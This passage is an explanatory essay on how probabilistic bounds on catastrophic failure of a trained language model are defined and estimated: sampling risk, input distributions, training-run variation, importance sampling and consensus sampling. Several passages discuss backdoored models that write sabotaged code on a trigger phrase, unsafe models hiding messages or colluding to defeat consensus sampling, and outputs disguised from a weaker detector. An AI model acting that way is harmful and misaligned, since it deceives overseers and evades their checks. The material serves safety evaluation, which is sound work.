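# What the Probability Ranges Over When Bounding Catastrophic Failure of a Single Trained Model

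## What can vary when a trained model is said to fail with some probability

A probabilistic safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system puts a number on how likely the system is to do serious harm. An example is "this model causes a catastrophe with probability at most one in a million." The model is a trained neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process sets. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center's research agenda, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, similarly counts a behavior as catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world", which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

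Engineers in other fields have long made claims of this kind, normally with a unit attached. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system they prefer a probability of failure per demand, and for aircraft it may make more sense to count per flight than per hour.

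The one-in-a-million claim has no unit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find the same gap in European law, which defines risk partly by the "probability of an occurrence of harm" without specifying which event the probability refers to. The chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction in a year does is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. The paper compares this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which could mean that rain fell on 40 percent of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40 percent of today, in which case some rain is nearly certain.

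A claim that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a single query leaves open what is random. The figure could be the share of failures if the same model answered the same query repeatedly, if it answered many different queries, or if the developer repeated the training and got a different model each time.

### From training run to harm

A training recipe is the data, code and settings that developers use to train a model. Each execution of the recipe, called a training run, has its own starting weights, data order and small hardware effects, so the same recipe can yield different final weights. A run produces one particular set of weights, written θ, and the randomness in the run is over by the time the developer deploys θ.

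Next, the model receives an input x, such as a user's question. An input distribution D gives each possible input a probability of being the one the model receives. Software engineers encountered this part of the problem decades ago. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, traces uncertainty about a program's failures to two main sources, which are not knowing which inputs make the program fail and not knowing which inputs it will receive. The program itself stays fixed while the inputs vary. The mailing-list essay *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* notes that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly. A reliability figure therefore applies to a program in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly between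 sites.

Random sampling affects a language model's output, unlike that of most ordinary programs. For a given input, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random, repeating until the answer is complete. We call all these draws together r. Two users who type the same question can get different answers because r differs. If the operator turns sampling off, the software always picks the most likely piece, so r no longer affects the output and the model behaves like a conventional program. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) concludes that a guarantee must quantify over this randomness and specify the model version or class it covers, since an update can change the behavior.

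The last thing that can vary is whether an output leads to harm. Instructions for making a poison, for example, cause harm only if someone follows them. Researchers therefore usually test the output instead of measuring the harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a language model as an automated judge, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The Alignment Research Center assumes a "catastrophe detector" but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build one with the properties it needs. A detector made from a weaker, trusted model might miss a catastrophic action that a stronger model had disguised, or flag a harmless one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that outputs observed in the lab are unlikely to give certainty about behavior elsewhere. It recommends tracing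 the causal pathways from hazard to harm and estimating how likely each one is.

In the notation below, C(θ, x, r) equals 1 if the output leads to a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. This is a simplification, since what happens after the output also depends partly on chance. Strictly speaking, a figure that researchers compute with a judge describes the judge's verdicts.

### Per-input risk, model risk and recipe risk

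Three quantities follow from the chain:

q(θ, x) = Pr over r [ C(θ, x, r) = 1 ]

p(θ) = average of q(θ, x) over inputs x drawn from D

R = average of p(θ) over the weights θ that the recipe could produce

The first, q(θ, x), is the per-input risk, where the model and input are fixed and only the sampling varies. Angell and colleagues estimate this quantity under the name "query-risk", using their judge as C. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The second, p(θ), is the model risk. The Alignment Research Center aims to estimate a version of it in which the model always gives the same output for the same input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. R is the recipe risk, which is not about any particular model.

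When someone is trying to make the model fail, the relevant figure is the largest value of q(θ, x) over all the inputs they could supply, not an average.

| Quantity | Holds fixed | Averages over | Takes the worst case of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input risk, q(θ, x) | weights, input | sampling | nothing |
| Model risk, p(θ) | weights, input distribution | sampling, inputs | nothing |
| Recipe risk, R | recipe, input distribution | sampling, inputs, training runs | nothing |
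| Adversarial risk, max over x of q(θ, x) | weights | sampling | inputs |

Jones and colleagues also use a hybrid, the "worst-query risk", which is the highest per-input risk among n queries drawn from D. Because it covers only the sampled queries, it can be much lower than the risk on an input that a determined attacker would find.

### Three recipes with the same average

Consider three imaginary recipes, each with a recipe risk of one in a million per query.

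- **Recipe A.** Every run yields a model that fails at random, with a chance of one in a million on any query whatever.
- **Recipe B.** One run in a million yields a model that fails on every query. All the other runs yield models that never fail.
- **Recipe C.** Every run yields a model that fails with certainty on a one-in-a-million share of inputs, as D weighs them, and never on any other input.

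A developer trains one model from each recipe and has each model answer a million independent queries from D. For A and C, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. For B, the chance is one in a million, because the model fails either on all the queries or on none.

The expected number of failures is one in all three cases, though Recipe B has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing its million failures. The expected number is a poor guide when even one failure is unacceptable, and it is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote on this same case, a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million risk each. They give the chance of at least one harmful output as approximately 1, which is the expected number, when the chance is 63%. Multiplying the number of queries by the risk per query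 gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, and the bound is close to that chance only when it is small.

Recipes A and C both give a figure of 63%, but they differ when a user asks the same question a million times. The chance of at least one failure is still 63% for a model from A, while a model from C would fail either every time or never. What Jones and colleagues call "behavior frequency", the share of queries whose per-input risk exceeds some threshold, distinguishes the two. With a threshold of one half, it is zero for A and one in a million for C.

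A single test query is enough to expose a bad model from B, but a model from A or C has a 99.9% chance of getting through a thousand test queries without a failure.

If an attacker who knows the weights chooses the input, that knowledge doesn't help against A, because every input carries the same tiny risk and the attacker can only keep trying. It nearly always doesn't help against B either, because the model almost certainly has no failing input, and if it is the bad one, it fails without an attacker. Against C, the attacker can pick a failing input and is certain to succeed.

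| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe risk | one in a million | one in a million | one in a million |
| Model risk | one in a million for every model | 1 for one model in a million, 0 for the rest | one in a million for every model |
| At least one failure in a million independent queries | about 63% | one in a million | about 63% |
| Failure on one query that the attacker picks | one in a million | one in a million | certain |

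Failure is certain only if the attacker can find a failing input, and having the weights does not guarantee that. The Alignment Research Center describes a model that acts catastrophically only when its input solves a particular logic puzzle. If the puzzle is hard enough, an attacker could read every weight and still be unable to find such an input.

### A coin already tossed

Frequentist probability is the long-run share of cases in which an event occurs when someone repeats a random procedure. A fair coin, for example, lands heads in about half of a long series of tosses. If someone tosses the coin once and covers it, a frequentist can still say that such tosses come up heads half the time, but that describes the procedure, and this coin is already heads or tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls the underlying difficulty the problem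 of the single case. If only actual outcomes count, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Imagining an endless series of further tosses avoids this, but the answer then depends on tosses nobody makes. It also depends on what someone chooses to count as a repetition. A man's chance of living to 80 is one number among men and another among non-smokers. The choice matters for neural networks as well. The Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a randomly sampled one would give a "terrible estimate" of its risk, because the network was selected by training rather than by chance.

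Epistemic probability is the degree of belief that given evidence supports, and it can concern a fact that is already settled but unknown. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, published in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter tosses a coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks for "your" probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then repeat their earlier answer of 50–50, which now reflects only their ignorance because the outcome is no longer random. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin and would give a different number, and neither answer is a mistake. He sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first 50–50 depended on trusting him. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a covered coin that is known to be biased, though nobody knows which way. His frequentist refuses to say the probability of heads is one-half, because a biased coin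 cannot land heads half the time in the long run. His Bayesian, who treats probabilities as states of information, says one-half because the evidence favors neither side.

Recipe B is like the covered coin, because once the training run is over, the model either always fails or never does. The recipe produces bad models with a frequency of one in a million. For the deployed model, that number can only be a degree of belief, and a single test query should move it to 0 or 1. With recipe A, one in a million is the frequency at which a single model fails, because each new answer is another trial.

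Even this contrast depends on what the analyst treats as known. The random draws in a language model typically come from a pseudorandom number generator, which is a deterministic algorithm, so anyone who knew its internal state could predict them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that an uncertainty can count as chance in one analysis and as missing knowledge in another. For practical purposes, it is still reasonable to treat the probabilities of these draws as frequencies. Spiegelhalter lists such generators, along with dice and roulette wheels, among the few things for which it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability.

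### Bounds and estimates

The words "at most" make the one-in-a-million claim an upper bound, which is wrong only if the true value lies above it. An estimate is a best guess and can miss in either direction. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sampled answers to a query are harmful. The estimated per-input risk is 0.001, and the 95% confidence interval, which Angell and colleagues calculate for this case, runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018 (their footnote misprints the upper end by a factor of ten). If none of the 10,000 answers had been harmful, the estimate would be zero, but the 95% upper bound would be about 0.0003.

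The gap between those last two numbers gives developers leeway in what they report. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to collect little data if it reports zero for any harm it has not yet observed. If it reports the upper confidence bound instead, it deliberately overstates the risk and has to gather more data to lower the figure. They attribute the zero to frequentists, which is a little unfair because confidence bounds are also a frequentist tool.

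A bound from testing, such as "at most one in a million, with 95% confidence", contains a second probability, which ranges over something different from the first. The 95% refers to repeated draws of the test sample. In at least 95% of them, the method gives a bound no lower than the true value. A mathematical proof about the weights could avoid the second probability. The Alignment Research Center hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that acts catastrophically on purpose. It is not aiming for a proof, and it considers accurate estimates of such small risks probably infeasible to compute.

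A bound on one quantity does not guarantee the same bound on another. For example, Recipe B has a recipe risk of at most one in a million, but one of the models it can produce fails on every query.

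## Probability over the model's own random sampling

The per-input risk, q(θ, x), is the probability of a harmful answer when the model and the input are fixed and only the sampling is random. Of all the probabilities a safety claim could state, it comes closest to an ordinary frequency. A tester can put the same question to the same model 10,000 times and count the harmful answers, without making assumptions about who will use the model or about training runs that never took place. The model also computes the probabilities it samples from, so they are available before each draw.

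### How the software draws an answer

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a customer-service example with four possible actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

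| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

If denying the request were the harmful action, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would make it about 100 times as likely, with no change to the weights. Operators can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes some rare answers impossible. Per-input risk therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a claim that omits the settings is incomplete.

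The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. A tester can therefore use the model to compute the probability of any given answer. The per-input risk is the sum of these probabilities over all harmful answers. This sum has an exact value, but testers have to estimate it because nobody can list all the harmful answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just 20 tokens.

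The draws are pseudorandom, so an operator who fixes the generator's starting number, or seed, and controls the rest of the computation will get the same answer every time, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also describes small shifts in the probabilities between runs. At ordinary temperatures, these shifts matter little when the question is whether a harmful answer turns up once in a thousand tries or once in a million.

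### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training). The researchers first generated one "greedy" answer to each request, always picking the most likely token, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. An automated judge scored every answer for harmfulness. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

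| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the count rose from one request to 56. These answers are far from catastrophic, but they show that a model can look safe on a request because nobody has asked often enough.

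The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Some of the growth in the table could also come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would flag 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were harmless. The judge must have made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's answers, or Olmo's figure would have been much higher than 17.9%.

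*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found variation with far fewer samples. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 answers. At temperature 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13–24% of prompts.

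Many of these flips were between refusing and giving a hedged answer. When Larsen counted hedged answers as refusals, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was also concentrated in borderline topics. In a closer look at one model, Llama-3.1-8B gave its most common type of answer fewer than 16 times out of 20 on 89% of the copyright-related prompts, but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

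Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, three answers matched the majority label of all 20 about 95% of the time. The majority label is the wrong measure for catastrophic risk, because a model that complies once in 20 tries is still labeled "refuse". A tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer whose probability is one in 10,000.

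### Estimating the risk with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for having done so. Let t(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y, and u(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) equal 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-input risk is then the sum of t(y)·h(y) over all possible answers. With n answers drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

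q̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [t(yᵢ) / u(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

Each harmful answer counts for less than one if the proposal gives it more often than the tested model does. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated estimates, because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

Σ u(y) · [t(y) / u(y)] · h(y) = Σ t(y) · h(y) = q

The cancellation works only if the proposal has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the tested model could give.

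Suppose the tested model gives its only harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000, and the proposal gives that answer half the time. Of 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 would be harmful, and each would count as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct risk of 0.0001. A tester who drew 500 answers directly from the tested model would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

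The researchers make the proposal by steering the tested model, adjusting its internal activity as it runs to make harmful answers more likely. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the tested model may almost never give those answers itself, which makes the estimates erratic. To keep the two models close, the researchers can blend their token probabilities or have the steered model start an answer and the tested model finish it. For each tested model, they chose the settings using 10% of the requests, then used a single proposal for all the requests.

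The method generally matched the results of drawing 10,000 answers directly while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest risks, because the request-by-request comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by direct sampling. The estimator is unbiased, but if the proposal almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, nearly every estimate will be too low, and only rare, very large estimates will bring the average up to the true value. Steering a model toward complying with harmful requests, for example, wouldn't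 necessarily make it sabotage code more often. The method also requires access to the weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Using the probabilities to lower the risk

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the models' probabilities to reduce the risk instead of measuring it. Its method needs no judge, which matters for harms that inspection can't reliably find, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a security hole in a long program.

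The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The operator also sets a maximum number of rounds, R (not the recipe risk, which has the same letter). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would give that answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
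4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, meaning give no answer.

For every fixed prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer with its average probability across all k models. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average and leaves the average of the answer's s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. The risk in each round is therefore at most the average risk of those s models, and the factor of R follows because there are at most R rounds.

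Here is an invented example with three models, two of them safe:

| | Harmless answer A | Harmless answer B | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.001 |
| Model 3 (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.2 | 0.1995 | 0.001 |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would cause harm 33% of the time. With five rounds of consensus sampling, the chance of harm is 0.23%, within the guaranteed limit of 0.5%. This is higher than the 0.1% risk from using Model 1 or Model 2 alone, but the operator doesn't know which models have that lower risk.

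The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. With R rounds, the chance of this is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of the bottom row, about 0.4. That is 7.7% with five rounds and 60% with one. Z depends on how much the models' answers overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. In one of their examples, with two safe models out of three and a modest overlap, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Getting that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on the risk to 44 times the safe models' average.

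In a talk of the same title, Kalai (2025) says that the guarantee is of little use for harms that today's models produce perhaps 5% of the time, since multiplying 5% by 10 gives a bound of 50%. It is more useful for hidden messages or deliberately planted security holes, which a safe model should almost never produce.

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts. One of the three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every image it generated. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out an unsafe rate of up to 12%. Abstention was also about as easy to avoid as possible, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

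*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in consensus sampling. The algorithm abstained 72–83% of the time in the paper's tests. Unsafe models could also collude to make it reject good answers by giving those answers very low probabilities. The paper's alternative, reliable consensus sampling, never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the answers it rejected.

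The fallback answer adds a term, (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U), to the limit on the risk, where ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper argues that this term becomes negligible with enough rounds. But (1 − Z)^R is the original algorithm's abstention rate, which was far from negligible in the paper's own tests.

The paper reports a "safe rate" of 68–83% for the replacement and 1–20% for the original. The safe rate is the share of runs in which a safe model supplied the answer, so every abstention lowers the original's rate. But unsafe models supplied the answer in only 8–16% of runs with the original, compared with 17–32% with the replacement. These models were simulated, and an answer from an unsafe model isn't always harmful. Still, if a single bad answer could be catastrophic and an abstention is merely inconvenient, the original looks like the better choice.

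### Turning the randomness off

At temperature zero, the model decodes greedily, always picking the most likely next token, so in principle the risk on each input can only be 0 or 1. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a greedy test gives a risk of zero whenever the greedy answer is safe, however much probability the model assigns to harmful answers.

An operator who tests at temperature zero but deploys at temperature 1 has measured the wrong settings, and can easily fix the mistake by repeating the test at temperature 1. Greedy (temperature-zero) tests can overestimate risk, although Joshi and colleagues say they systematically underestimate it. For example, if a harmful answer has a 60% chance under sampling and is also the greedy answer, the greedy test gives 100%. In Larsen's experiment, the models complied least often at temperature 1, possibly because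 their answers were less coherent.

Deploying at temperature zero is a harder case because a per-input risk of zero is then correct, but it doesn't reflect how close the model came to a different answer. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. If "butter" were the start of something harmful, the per-input risk would be zero, just as it would be if "butter" had a probability of one in a trillion. Yet a tiny disturbance could change the outcome at 0.499 but not at one in a trillion.

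Such disturbances happen in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature zero, and Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical answers for only 17.6% of prompts. The labels changed for 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes came from the judge, which gave conflicting labels to identical answers for 9 of 154 Qwen2.5-7B prompts.

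Software that always adds in the same order removes this variation, and some serving systems have begun to adopt it. *LLM-42* (2026) finds it a poor fit for live services because a single request that needs it can slow down every other request in the same batch; in the paper's test, throughput fell by 56%. Most operators who set the temperature to zero will therefore still have some randomness. It is less convenient than sampling randomness because it depends on other people's traffic and the model does not compute its probabilities.

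### Harm that depends on the input

Models like those from Recipe C are dangerous even without random sampling. One example is a model with a planted backdoor, which almost always writes sabotaged code when the prompt contains a certain phrase and almost never does otherwise. A tester who drew 10,000 answers to an ordinary prompt would learn little more than from the first answer. The unsafe source in the image experiment was an extreme case, since it gave its own hidden-message image a probability of 1.

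Consensus sampling offers some protection here, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. It offers less against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak often works on many models.

Even without a backdoor, the risk on one input can differ greatly from the risk on a very similar one. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. They estimated Phi-4's risk at about one in a million for the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and at 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" For Llama-3.1-8B, a different rewording raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28%. These are the worst of the 25 versions in each case, but ordinary users could easily have typed them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language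 Models* (2026) accordingly estimates the risk on a fixed prompt separately from the risk over a distribution of prompts.

The fixed input is hard to define for an agent, a system that acts through software tools and reads the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token can turn an order lookup into an escalation. The agent then receives a different reply, which becomes part of its next input. Live databases and web pages can also change between runs. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user. The estimate would then depend on the simulated user's behavior as well as the model's own sampling.

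## Probability over a distribution of inputs

The Alignment Research Center writes model risk, p(θ), as the chance that its catastrophe detector, C, returns 1 for the output of a fixed model, M, on an input x from the distribution D:

Pr over x drawn from D [ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

The Center's running example is an AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. It must never suggest building something like a doomsday device. Only the project description is random, so the probability is the share of descriptions, weighted by D, for which the assistant suggests something catastrophic. The estimate would matter less if the developer could run C on every output before anyone acted on it, but the Center assumes this would cost too much.

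### What a run of clean tests supports

The simplest method is to draw n inputs from D, run the model on each and count the catastrophes. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. For a tester who sees none, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million clean tests. A developer who expects a billion queries and wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe needs the probability of catastrophe per query to be no more than about 10⁻¹¹. Showing that by testing would take 300 billion clean tests, or nearly ten years at 1,000 tests a second.

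The 95% ranges over the inputs a tester might draw, and the model is fixed. Suppose an engineer builds in a fault that 1% of inputs trigger. If many testers each draw 300 inputs, about 5% of them will miss the fault and wrongly report a bound just under 1%. A clean run gives the engineer, who knows about the fault, no reason to be 95% confident in that bound.

When p is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion queries, the first gives about a 10% chance of a catastrophe and the second about a one in 100 billion chance.

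### Four ways to estimate a rare output

Wu and Hilton tested whether other methods could estimate such probabilities with a limited number of runs. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, at temperature zero. Instead of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event with the same structure, the model picking one particular "target" token as its next token. The inputs were strings of independently chosen random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, drawn from eight distributions.

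To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, random testing has a 48% chance of producing the most common of these targets at least once, and a 0.007% chance of producing the rarest.

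Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, drawing them from a proposal distribution that makes the target more likely. Angell and colleagues instead applied importance sampling to a model's answers.

The simpler version adjusts the token probabilities at each position in the input separately. It uses a linear approximation to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's score on average, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely. It then draws a new batch of inputs, recalculates the estimates and repeats. This version misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token appears to raise it.

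The other version takes a random walk through the inputs using Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling technique. At each step it picks a position, proposes a replacement token that seems likely to raise the target's score, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on high-scoring inputs. Because the score depends on the whole input, the walk can find combinations of tokens that score highly together.

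Both versions require finding inputs that produce the target. The remaining two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolate from these to cases that never occurred.

Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations just before the model computes its output scores. It splits each record into a component along a direction chosen for its relevance to the target and the remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, which turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and calculates the share that would produce the target.

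For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 records, about 6.6 have an extreme first part and 6.6 an extreme second part, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion pairs have both. The estimate is therefore 10⁻⁸, which is correct if the parts are independent but too low if they tend to be extreme together. This can happen even though the method makes the parts uncorrelated, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The method also has no advantage over random testing when only one part matters.

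The last method, a simple baseline, measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average score over the eight distributions. The first row is the best score possible using the same estimate for every target, which is roughly what random testing achieves.

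| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. Of the four methods, only the random walk did better on the largest model than on the smallest, but even its score of 1.48 is what an estimator would get if all its estimates were about 11 times too high, or all nearly 4 times too low. Performance also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on one and 2.30 on another.

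These results are a long way from a safety claim about a real model. A developer worried about a single token could block it, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge, but the harms that matter involve long outputs or a series of actions. Real prompts also don't consist of independently chosen tokens.

### The cost of an estimate that is too low

The scores in the table also depend on a correction that a developer could not make. The methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that anyone who knew enough true probabilities to fit the formula would have little need for the estimates.

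Their replacement is a family of losses that stay finite at zero:

loss = ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalizes an estimate ten times too low exactly as much as one ten times too high. To compare targets of different rarity, the researchers also weight each loss by a power of p, so that the same relative error gives about the same loss at any p.

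They also propose a new estimator based on splitting, a technique from physics that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches a first threshold, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the probability of passing them all is 10⁻⁹. The estimator works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a population of artificial activations from it.
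2. Score each one by how close the target token is to winning.
3. Set a threshold, record the share that reaches it and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors and randomly alter the copies, keeping them above the threshold and plausible under the fitted distribution.
5. Repeat until the target wins, then multiply the recorded shares.

Parulekar and Liu tested the estimator on Wu and Hilton's three models and eight distributions. With α = 1.5, it beat all the older methods they compared on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, it lost to quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest targets, and so avoids the heavy penalty for underestimating. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest targets, which would be the most dangerous mistake in a safety claim.

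A tendency to overestimate is useful to someone who wants an upper bound, but it doesn't guarantee one, because the next estimate could be too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical estimation, not certification. The artificial activations might not correspond to any text that a user could type, and the fitted distribution can be wrong at the extremes that matter. Even the "true" probabilities are imprecise at the bottom of the range, because a target with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

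### Estimating without finding a failure

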